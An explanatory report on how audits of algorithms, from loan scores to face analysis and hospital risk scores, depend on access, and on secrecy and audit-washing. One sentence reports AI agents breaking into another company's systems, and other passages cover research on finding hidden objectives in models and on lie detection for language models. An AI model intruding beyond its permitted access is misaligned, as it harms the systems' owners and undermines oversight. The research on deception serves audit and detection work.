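# Closed technical audits of algorithmic systems and public scrutiny: who sees what, and what each can establish

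## What reviewers can see, and what that lets them conclude

An algorithm audit is a structured test of an algorithmic system against a stated claim, rule or standard, such as a discrimination law, a security requirement or a claim in the maker's advertising. The system may be a formula for setting welfare payments, a program that ranks job applicants or a large language model. Laws in New York City, California and the European Union now require audits or similar assessments of some systems, as Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

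Many audits of algorithmic systems are closed, meaning that the access, the evidence or the full findings stay confidential, even if the company publishes a summary. Public scrutiny comes from reporters, academics and sometimes the people the system scores, who have no duty of secrecy to the company and can publish their evidence and methods. Closed reviewers usually see more of the system than these outsiders do, but anyone can check the outsiders' work.

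Writers disagree over whether an audit must be independent. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) includes independence in its definition. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, accepts that the auditor may work inside the organisation that built the system. Goodman and Trehu, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, find the same split in legislation, where "audit" can mean a company's self-assessment or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data. Readers can therefore conclude very little from the word "audit" unless they also know who did the work and what the auditor could examine.

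### Who carries out an audit

In an internal audit, the organisation that builds or runs a system has its own staff examine it. They usually have access to everything, and their employer decides what to disclose. In a commissioned audit, the organisation chooses or pays an outside firm or team. In an independent audit, the organisation neither chooses nor pays the outside auditors. Commissioned audits cause the most confusion, because a company can truthfully call a firm external even when it has picked the firm, paid it and agreed what it will examine.

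Regulators may have legal power to demand records, which journalists do not. Journalists and academics work from public data, leaked or requested documents, and outputs they can obtain from outside the system. Some rebuild the algorithm, at the risk of legal retaliation from its owner. Users see only their own results, but a few hundred users can pool theirs into a data set. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders can see behaviour that may never appear in a controlled test.

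An investigator's role is a poor guide to their access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by the material an investigator holds, because the same party may hold different material in different incidents. In the paper, the investigator with the least access is typically a regulator or response team that arrives after something has gone wrong and can get more access only if the model's owner cooperates.

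### One loan score and four kinds of access

For example, a bank might score loan applications with a program it bought from a vendor. The program reads twenty items from the form and the credit file, including income, existing debts and years at the current address, and returns a score from 0 to 1,000. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 600.

A reviewer with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. This lets her test how changing an input affects the output. If a bank uses the system to score applicants, she can submit an invented application, change only the applicant's age from 34 to 64, and see whether the score drops, without relying on the vendor's claims about age. She can't learn how many older customers the bank turns away, because she doesn't know who applies. She also can't tell whether a low score came from the model or from a filter in front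 of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) counts this last problem among the main limits of the method.

White-box access lets a reviewer inspect the system's code, parameters or internal workings. If the score is a weighted sum of twenty items, she can read the whole policy in an afternoon and see how it would treat any applicant, including kinds nobody has thought to test. If it is a neural network, its parameters are unlabelled numbers, but she can still calculate which small changes to an application move the score most, and so find bad decisions far more efficiently than by guessing. Security testers use the term grey-box access for a partial view between black-box and white-box, such as seeing the raw probability behind a yes or no. None of this access shows her who actually applies.

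An auditor with outside-the-box access sees documents, training data, deployment records or internal test results. She may find that the vendor built the score from loans made in a single region, or that its engineers measured a gap between men and women before launch and shipped the product anyway. Casper and colleagues value such material because it lets an auditor trace a fault to a decision and helps her choose tests the developer has not already run. Deployment records also cover how the software is used, such as the cutoff of 600 and how often loan officers override it.

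Outcome data are records of what the system decided about real people and what happened to them afterwards. They can show whether a bank refuses women more often than men. They can also show whether women repay more reliably than men with the same score, which would suggest that the score underrates women. But the records contain no repayment history for applicants the bank refused, so they can't show whether it should have lent to them.

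Companies also tend to hand over outcome data in altered form. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two systems, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The simulated auditors had a basic task, measuring gaps between groups, and used aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Removing fields and anonymising people could sharply raise the error rate on individual records. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that incomplete data were more likely to understate a disparity than to produce a false one. Synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the real ones) also tended to hide disparities. Aggregate figures with a little random noise added to protect individuals performed fairly well on a range of fairness measures,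 but an auditor who has only aggregates can't investigate why a gap exists or examine a group that nobody tabulated.

Authors define these categories differently. Casper and colleagues classify source code as "outside-the-box" access, which seems odd for a loan score, where the code may be most of the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats training data as white-box material and uses "grey-box" for logs and settings. A report that claims "white-box access" therefore needs to list what the reviewers could examine.

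### What 3,000 clean answers show

Suppose the bank promises to accept every applicant who meets its published criteria. An auditor sends the system 3,000 applications that meet them, and the system accepts all 3,000. What can she conclude about how often the system rejects applicants who meet the criteria?

Call the true rate *p*. The chance that a single query passes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 3,000 independent queries all pass is (1 − *p*)^3000. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run becomes implausible, and by convention sets that at a 5% chance:

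(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 3,000 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the system failed more than once per thousand trials on average, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be less than 5%.

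That result is useful but limited, because a bank with 200,000 qualifying applicants a year could wrongly refuse up to 200 of them and still be within the bound. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the auditor would need 30,000 clean answers.

The bound also holds only if the test inputs are a random sample of those the system receives in real use. If the auditor made up the applications herself, the bound covers only the sort of application she makes up. Even a random sample may give only a loose bound for a minority within it. If 60 of the 3,000 applications came from people who had recently arrived in the country, the bound for that group is 3/60, or 5%. And when someone searches for a weak spot on purpose, as fraudsters do, the failure rate in average use is not a measure of the risk. Casper and colleagues state more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box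 system "without additional assumptions", and the rule of three relies on the assumption that the sample represents real use.

Using 3,000 clean answers to bound the failure rate also assumes that the bank handles test applications like any others. Test applications can be easy to spot because they may arrive from one account within an hour, or in pairs that differ in a single field. A bank that recognises them can apply a more generous rule to them. The answers would then bound the failure rate for test applications but not for customers, and sending three million queries would not change that.

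Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how well an auditor could catch this kind of cheating. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who, when asked about one case, reports the model's answer to a similar case that gets the opposite verdict. They then trained detectors to separate honest answers from substituted ones. A detector that saw only the final yes or no scored 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and neither more queries nor more computing power improved it. Showing the detector the raw score behind the answer and then the model's internal layers added about 0.19 on average. These were toy models with five inputs, so the 0.19 probably won't carry over to a commercial product. The chance-level result should apply more widely, since a bare "yes" contains no trace of which case produced it.

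An auditor without internal access has other ways to guard against the bank recognising her queries and answering them differently. She can apply through the same channel as ordinary customers, at an ordinary pace, so that the bank can't tell her applications from theirs. She can also collect decision letters from real applicants and compare them with the answers she gets to identical queries. Neither method needs the bank's cooperation, and both are easier for outsiders to use than for an auditor working through a test account set up by the bank.

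The clean run also applies only to the version of the system that gave the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) collects cases of related problems in research on platforms. The algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, and elsewhere companies supplied data with errors that undermined published papers, or data that did not match what users saw. These cases need not have involved bad faith, since companies update software all the time.

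An auditor therefore has to confirm that the audited version is the deployed one. She can compute a digital fingerprint of the program she tested and compare it with that of the program on the bank's live server. She can also take a random sample of last week's real decisions, run the same applications through her copy, and check whether she gets the same scores and, with the cutoff at 600, the same decisions. The second check also catches changes outside the program. If the bank raises its cutoff from 600 to 640, the fingerprint and the scores stay the same, but the sample will include refused applicants who scored 620. Both checks require more access than a query box gives, and their results hold only until the next update.

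### Why companies keep evidence secret, and how

Companies give several reasons for withholding evidence from reviewers or the public. Some are stronger than others, but each justifies withholding less than companies tend to claim.

Trade secrets are the reason given most often for withholding information. The vendor of the loan score has spent money on its weights and code, and a competitor could copy them. That would justify keeping the code from competitors and from any auditor who also works for one. It doesn't justify withholding refusal rates by age group from anybody, because a competitor can't rebuild the product from them. The hard cases are those in which commercially valuable information is also evidence about the system. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites an unnamed person with knowledge of past dealings with AI laboratories, who said that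 the property the laboratories most want to protect can also be evidence about a model's risk, and that this can lead to arguments and redactions.

Protecting personal data is a sound reason to keep individual loan files from the public, but a weak reason to keep them from an auditor in a secure room or to keep properly protected totals from the public. Zaccour and colleagues go further and treat published aggregate statistics as the minimum that any organisation should offer, which should supplement auditors' access to individual records and never replace it. Their simulations give this argument some support by showing that the usual privacy measures degrade the evidence that would reveal a disparity.

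Security justifies withholding the parameters of a dangerous model, or a working method of attack that the developer has not yet fixed, from people who might misuse it. It does not justify concealing that the flaw exists, at least once there is a fix. Even access limited to querying a model carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues list research in which outsiders used such access to extract training data or to train copies of a model. This risk is a reason to know who the auditors are and watch what they do, but a poor reason to exclude auditors altogether.

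If loan applicants learn that three more months at the same address add forty points to their score, some will lie about how long they have lived there. The bank can therefore fairly keep the exact weights from applicants, but this doesn't justify keeping them from a regulator, who isn't applying for a loan. An auditor also has good reason to keep her test cases from the bank, since the bank could use them to game the audit.

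Companies seldom give legal liability as a public reason for secrecy. Casper and colleagues suggest it as a motive, since deep access could expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation and possibly lead to lawsuits. Fear of liability explains a good deal of secrecy but justifies very little of it. A company may keep its lawyers' advice private, but the people harmed have the strongest claim to see evidence of that harm, even though they are the people the company would most like to keep it from.

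Secrecy takes a few standard forms. A non-disclosure agreement binds the reviewer personally and may cover the findings as well as the material. Redaction removes passages, though readers can usually see that something is missing. The company may also reserve a right to review the text before publication. Checking a draft for passwords and customers' names is ordinary prudence, but a right to approve the conclusions gives the company control over what the audit reports. Contracts do not always make clear which of these rights the company has, and an outsider who sees only the published report cannot tell.

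Confidentiality clauses also appear in laws meant to make systems more transparent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points to examples in California's consumer privacy act and in the EU's data protection regulation and Digital Services Act.

External reviewers can face tight restrictions even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

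Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors deeper access to a model while limiting the risk of leaks. Auditors could run white-box tests through software interfaces that prevent them from copying the model, or work in rooms on the developer's premises, as in international nuclear inspections. Casper and colleagues also point to financial auditing, where contracts and regulators have long held auditors to confidentiality. They argue that such arrangements reduce the risk of a leak to about the level that companies already accept from their own employees, whom rivals are always trying to hire. Technical safeguards are less developed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute of hardware that protects the model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer, so far only on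 small systems not in live use.

### Whether an audit has to explain the harm

How much access a serious audit needs has been in dispute since early 2024. Casper and colleagues wrote mainly about large AI models. As far as the public knew, outside auditors had until then examined these models by sending queries and reading limited documentation. Casper and colleagues found five faults in black-box auditing: it gives no general understanding of a system, it can't examine the components separately, its results can mislead, its explanations are unreliable, and it offers little help with repairs. Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, answered all five in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog.

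She accepts the facts about components, explanations and repairs but denies that they are faults. She argues that an audit exists to decide whether something is going wrong. If a hospital's risk score treats Black patients badly, an audit that shows this has succeeded, and finding the cause is the job of whoever has to fix it. She adds that this should be someone other than the auditor, since an auditor who sells repairs has a reason to find repairable problems.

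For much auditing, it seems enough to know what a system does without knowing why. A woman wrongly refused a loan is no better off for knowing which layer of the network caused the refusal. But some rules concern reasons as well as results. If the law forbids a lender to use a certain trait, or entitles a refused customer to a true explanation, an auditor has to establish the cause of a refusal, and refusal rates alone cannot show it. Casper and colleagues cite European rights to explanation as an example. Understanding how a system works is also one of the few ways to predict what it will do before it is in use. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation with three staff among Casper's co-authors, wants its evaluations to establish both that a system shows a behaviour and why.

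On whether black-box audits can give a general understanding of a system, Casper and colleagues object that auditors must guess which inputs to try. O'Neil replies that she doesn't guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get and sees "how actual people were actually treated". She gets those data from companies that volunteer them or from regulators that insist. Her reply therefore depends on records, such as a bank's loan files, that most journalists and academics never get. The black-box auditors Casper and colleagues describe can only query the system. Her post is really a defence of outcome data, and a strong one, but such data can reveal little about a model that nobody has used yet, or about a failure so rare that the records don't contain one.

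The remaining objection is that black-box results mislead, because a system can pass statistical tests of discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is bad. O'Neil says this needn't concern an auditor if the system consistently passes a whole battery of tests. But results can change. A score that relies on years at the same address may treat two groups alike this year and very differently after a wave of evictions. Her position therefore requires repeated audits, which few companies buy. She also doesn't address the other half of the objection, that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to pass them. When the evidence is historical records, the developer can get the same effect by choosing which records to hand over.

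The case for letting reviewers look inside a model also has weaknesses. Casper and colleagues concede in an appendix that nobody could yet explain in detail how the leading models work, so some of the benefits they claimed for white-box access had yet to be shown. Later experiments support some of them. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found an objective that its developers had hidden in it, while a team that could only query the model did not. They also cite a study in which lie detectors that used a model's internals only weakly outperformed those that used its text alone.

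Their own experiments suggest that the answer depends on what the auditor is asking. To see what helps an auditor measure a fairness gap, meaning the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, they built 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps. They varied how much of the classifier the auditor could see, how many queries she could send, and how large a statistical model she could train to analyse the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditor's model was reasonably large. More access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is the kind of question O'Neil addresses, and the result supports her, since a gap between average outputs can be measured from the outputs themselves.

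The results were different for detecting lies by language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internals, detectors scored 0.90 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With 100 transcripts and a single internal layer, they scored 0.92, and further layers added almost nothing. But the detectors had been trained on one type of lie. On other types, even those with full access and all the data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on some of these types more access lowered the scores. An auditor who inspects a model's internals can be falsely confident in the result, as can one who only queries the model and finds no problems.

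Perhaps the most useful distinction comes from Cen and Alur, who want every auditor to have at least black-box access and treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which, as in court, one side carries the burden of proof. How much further access the auditor needs depends on who must prove what. If the auditor must prove that the bank discriminates, outputs may well be enough, because one solid disparity in the loan files would prove it. Zaccour and colleagues found that poor data mostly hide disparities, so a disparity that shows up anyway is credible. If the bank must prove that its system is safe or fair, outputs alone will rarely be enough. They don't show how the system handles untested inputs, whether the bank recognised the tests, or how the next version will behave. O'Neil mostly describes the first task, and Casper and colleagues the second.

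The debate has since expanded beyond the model. Brundage and colleagues ask for incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs as well as access to the systems, because they see claims about safety as partly claims about how a company behaves. Access to these records would answer questions that neither side raised much in 2024, but it would also increase the amount of material that companies want to keep secret.

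### Audit-washing

Audit-washing, a term modeled on "greenwashing", is the use of an inadequate audit to make a system look sound. Goodman and Trehu describe a company that can claim the credit "without doing the work". They think a bad audit may be worse than none, because it deflects attention from the harm and can even excuse it.

Their clearest example is the outside assessment of a company's privacy programme that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires when it settles a privacy case. Such an assessment measures the company against its own goals, whereas an audit would use somebody else's standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance during a period when courts ruled against it several times, with some rulings suggesting that it had violated federal wiretapping law. Everything in the assessment may have been true, but it had little to do with what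 Google's critics were worried about.

Loose official standards can produce the same effect even when the company isn't being devious. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* argues that a standard can give authority to audits that meet its wording but miss its purpose. It cites research on New York City's hiring law, under which an audit can comply while assessing bias only in part. Payment adds to the problem because, as Casper and colleagues observe, companies prefer lenient auditors, and auditors have reason to become lenient if companies can shop around.

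The charge that an audit is a whitewash is sometimes unfair. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors published an 89-page report that called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Goodman and Trehu object instead that Facebook promised to adopt more of the proposals, though not all, and that nothing obliged it to adopt any. Even an honest audit can improve a company's image without requiring the company to act on the findings.

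Casper and colleagues name black-box audits as an example of the poor work that makes audit-washing possible, though O'Neil would presumably object. It is fairer to compare the claim with the test. "We sent 3,000 invented applications to the vendor's test server in March and found no errors" is a limited, accurate claim about a black-box audit. If the bank's website says "Independently audited for fairness" on the basis of the same work, that is audit-washing. It would still be audit-washing if the auditor had read every line of the code but never seen a loan file.

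## Face analysis software and a hospital risk score: two published findings and what the vendors did

Two of the best-known public audits examined commercial products without the vendors' cooperation. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that labels a photographed face male or female, using only the black-box access available to any developer who signs up for the service. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used one hospital's records of scores, costs and illness to study a score that US hospitals use to pick patients for extra care. Both audits found large disparities, and vendors worked on the problem in both cases, but the evidence that the product on sale improved is much stronger for the face software.

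### A photo set of parliamentarians

Face analysis software can score well on a test set that contains few of the people it mislabels. Buolamwini and Gebru found that only 4.4% of the 500 public figures in one set, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), were darker-skinned women. A product that mislabelled all of them could still have been 95% accurate on that set.

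They therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries elect many women and together cover both ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist graded each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which helps doctors judge the risk of skin cancer. The first three types counted as lighter and the last three as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, and lighter-skinned men, the largest group, made up 30.3%. Most of the sitters face the camera in good light, so error rates on ordinary snapshots would probably be higher.

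In April and May 2017 the authors ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The products mislabelled these percentages of each group:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

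A buyer who saw only the last column might have thought all three products were fit for general use. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the product.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether differences between the photographs explained the pattern of errors, since the European parliaments' portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose. They looked at South Africa alone, whose 437 portraits were of good quality and included both darker and lighter faces, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so by the rule of three, finding no errors among them rules out only error rates above about 11%. That upper limit is still far below the three products' error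 rates of 24% to 36% for darker-skinned women in the same parliament.

The test could not show why the products failed. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that skin colour was only part of the reason, and that the training photographs may also have included too few women with similar facial shapes or styles of dress and hair. They could not check this because none of the companies disclosed their training data in their documentation.

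The audit also does not fully meet the definition of an independent audit, because Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm when the paper came out. This matters less than it would in a closed audit, because Microsoft's result was unflattering and anyone could download the portraits from the parliaments' websites and repeat the test.

### Testing the named companies again

The researchers borrowed their method of disclosure from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw warns the maker privately before telling the public. They sent the paper to the three companies on December 19, 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the findings and named the companies in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the paper was sent, Microsoft after 189 days, and Face++ after 190.

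Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same portraits through the products again in August 2018. They added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates, in percent, were:

| Product | Named in 2018 | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Lighter men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
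| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 0.0 |

All three named companies improved most on the groups where they had been worst, and none became less accurate for any group. Their error rates on the whole set fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. At the least, this shows that the problem was not too hard to fix and that poor lighting of dark skin did not make the errors unavoidable.

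IBM ran its own version of the audit on the new product and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Both figures may be correct, but a customer who acts on every answer would get an error rate closer to 17% for this group. Readers could find the reason for the difference because both sides had published their methods.

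The timing suggests that naming the companies caused the improvement, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies to be named were not chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because it was promoting its face recognition to police. They chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study, so the publicity had already reached Kairos.

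No one tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. In August 2018 their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6% respectively, in the same range as the named companies' rates a year earlier. This is consistent with unnamed companies having done nothing, but also with several other explanations.

Both rounds also used the same set of portraits. The researchers had not given it to any company, but the paper explained how to rebuild it, so a vendor could have tuned its product to pass. The error rates exclude faces that the software failed to find, so missing more faces would not have counted against a product.

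A later test partly settles the worry about tuning. In October 2019 Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Amazon too had by then been publicly audited and had released a new version, while no earlier study had audited Clarifai. In labelling sex, the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. The improvement evidently extended beyond parliamentarians. Celebrities may be unusually easy for these companies, whose products could also name most of the people in the photographs. But Clarifai's product had the 19-point gap even though it named 95% of them correctly.

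The same products did much worse at a task that the earlier audits had not covered. When Raji and colleagues tested them on estimating age, counting any answer within eight years as correct, the gap in accuracy between groups was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. Both were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test, which is probably the most useful lesson of the three studies. Some people object to software that guesses sex from a face however accurate it is, and they might also question what the first audit achieved.

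In June 2020, after protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Letters from senators and civil rights groups had already cited *Gender Shades*, so it surely had some influence, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the protests.

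### How a cost forecast understated illness

The hospital in the Obermeyer study runs a programme that gives patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the hospital uses a commercial risk score to ration them. Patients above the 97th percentile qualify automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital asks the patient's doctor to consider enrolment. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

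Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the 2013 to 2015 scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with their insurance claims and medical records. With this data and knowledge of the model's inputs and what it was trained to predict, they could trace the disparity to its source.

The model uses a year of insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. It does not use race. The hospital treats the predicted cost as a measure of how much care the patient will need.

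The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have passed an audit that tested only its cost predictions. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Cost depends on the care people receive as well as on how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less on average. All of these patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients, though they could not tell from their data how much each contributed.

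A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to incur the same costs and so get the same score. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension and anaemia in Black patients than in white patients with the same score.

A reviewer with only black-box access would probably have missed the racial disparity. She could not have submitted two patients who differed only in race, because the form has no field for it, and she would have had no medical records to compare with the scores. The case shows the value of the outcome data that O'Neil relies on in her dispute with Casper and colleagues. But Obermeyer and colleagues also needed to know what the model was predicting to explain the disparity.

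The researchers used a simulation to measure the effect on enrolment. Starting at the cutoff, they replaced healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health, which no algorithm knows in advance, so it does not show what a repaired algorithm would achieve. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the results were more modest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under a model that predicted total cost, and 26.7% under one that predicted active chronic conditions. Changing what the model predicted still nearly doubled their share.

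Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had drawn patients at random within each band of scores. That difference is small enough to be chance.

### What the manufacturer did

Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the score's manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. They took no money from the company and signed no confidentiality agreement that limited what they could report. The hospital, a customer of the manufacturer, held the records the researchers needed, so they could study the score despite the manufacturer's secrecy.

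When the researchers approached the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national records of 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same bias. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested keeping the model's inputs and training process but changing its target from future cost to an index that combined cost with health. In a trial of this change, the excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

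This test used stored records and did not measure which patients any hospital enrolled afterwards. The article describes an unpaid collaboration with the goal of including the improvements in "a future round of algorithm development". To show that the deployed product had changed, someone would need evidence that the manufacturer released a new version and that hospitals installed it. They would then have to repeat the comparison of scores and illness with newer patients. Raji and Buolamwini's job was much easier because they could send the same portraits to the vendors' services again.

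The case also complicates the argument for naming companies. The article does not name the manufacturer, yet the manufacturer had confirmed the finding and begun work on a remedy before publication. But the researchers were about to publish in a leading journal and had no obligation to keep quiet, so the prospect of publicity may have had some of the effect that naming had on the face software vendors.

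Outsiders can check less of this study than of *Gender Shades*. The patients' records have to stay private, so the researchers released their code with a synthetic data set. Readers can follow the method but can't confirm the disparity themselves. The manufacturer's replication strongly supports the finding, since the company had no incentive to confirm it. But the company's records are also confidential, and the public knows about the replication only from the article.

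### Current tests of face recognition

Labelling a face male or female is a different task from face recognition, which determines whether two photographs show the same person. NIST (2019) tested 189 recognition algorithms and found that many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm. In searches of a database for one person, however, some algorithms showed no such large difference, and those with the smallest differences were also among the most accurate.

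NIST still runs these tests and publishes the results for each algorithm. Its *FRTE Demographics* page has a table, last updated in March 2025, that covers two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. False negatives depend heavily on photograph quality, so better lighting or a camera at the right height can reduce them. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. False positives can occur even with perfect photographs, and a group may have more of them if the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from that group.

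To measure false positives, NIST compares portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 comparisons in 100,000 produce a false match overall, then reports the lowest and highest group rates and the ratio between them. Buyers who read the table can now see differences that are hidden in a single overall accuracy figure, like the ones that made the products look good in 2017.

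A small difference in false match rates between groups can become a large one when police search a database. Suppose an algorithm compares a suspect's photograph with 1,000 people of the same sex, age group and region, none of whom is the suspect. If the false match rate is 3 in 100,000, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^1000, or about 3%. If the rate for another group is ten times higher, the chance is about 26%. These figures are invented, and real searches may use a stricter threshold. The formula fails for algorithms that do more than compare the photograph with each entry in turn, and NIST says those need separate tests.

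NIST's testing has some of the strengths of both public and closed audits. Developers hand over working software, but they don't choose the photographs or control what NIST publishes. They decide which algorithm to submit, though, and a police force may be using one several years older. The tests also don't cover what officers do with a match.

NIST also runs regular public tests of software that estimates age, a task that the first face audits left out and on which Microsoft and Amazon did badly in 2019. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* that differences between demographic groups were falling among the newest algorithms that developers had sent to NIST.

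### How often published audits lead to change

The outcome of *Gender Shades* is not typical. For *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined the work of journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. They conclude that only some audits lead to outcomes such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule, and call such effects "fairly uncommon". They often could not tell whether academic audits had changed anything.

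These two cases don't establish how often published findings lead vendors to change their products, and that rate would be hard to calculate. A company may change its product without saying why, or years later. Most researchers publish once and move on, so a study with no recorded effect may have had one that nobody measured. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits of systems in public use, doesn't provide the rate either, because it covers what problems auditors had found and what they should examine next. Of those audits, 29 mainly concerned distortion, such as search results that favour certain news outlets, and 21 concerned discrimination.

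Birhane and colleagues find that academic audits tend to produce the most visible changes when they name their targets publicly and when reporters, campaigners or regulators take up the results. Many of the academic papers contained no concrete demands. The effects of journalists' investigations are better documented and include lawsuits, regulatory action and reforms to the systems. This may partly reflect what journalists choose to investigate, and newspapers also have an incentive to report the consequences of their own stories.

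The effects of commissioned audits are even harder to trace. Birhane and colleagues found that one law firm marketed much of its audit work as "privileged and confidential", and that consultancies gave little detail about their methods or results. Some of this work may have led companies to fix serious faults before outsiders noticed. If so, that work will seldom appear in a literature review, and the published record will understate what closed audits achieve.

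## Forensic DNA software: source code reviewed under court secrecy, then published

Closed reviews seldom leave outsiders anything to check, but the review of New York City's DNA software did. In 2016 a federal judge gave a defence expert the source code on condition that he didn't discuss it. She lifted the condition a year later, and ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published the code. Researchers then measured how much the expert's main finding mattered.

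The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) is probabilistic genotyping software. Laboratories use such software on samples that mix several people's DNA or contain very little of it, such as swabs from a gun.

### What a likelihood ratio measures

Analysts compare DNA at a small number of locations, called loci, where people differ. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the laboratory's data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the same data if an unrelated stranger contributed instead. The ratio supports the prosecution if it is above 1 and the defence if it is below 1.

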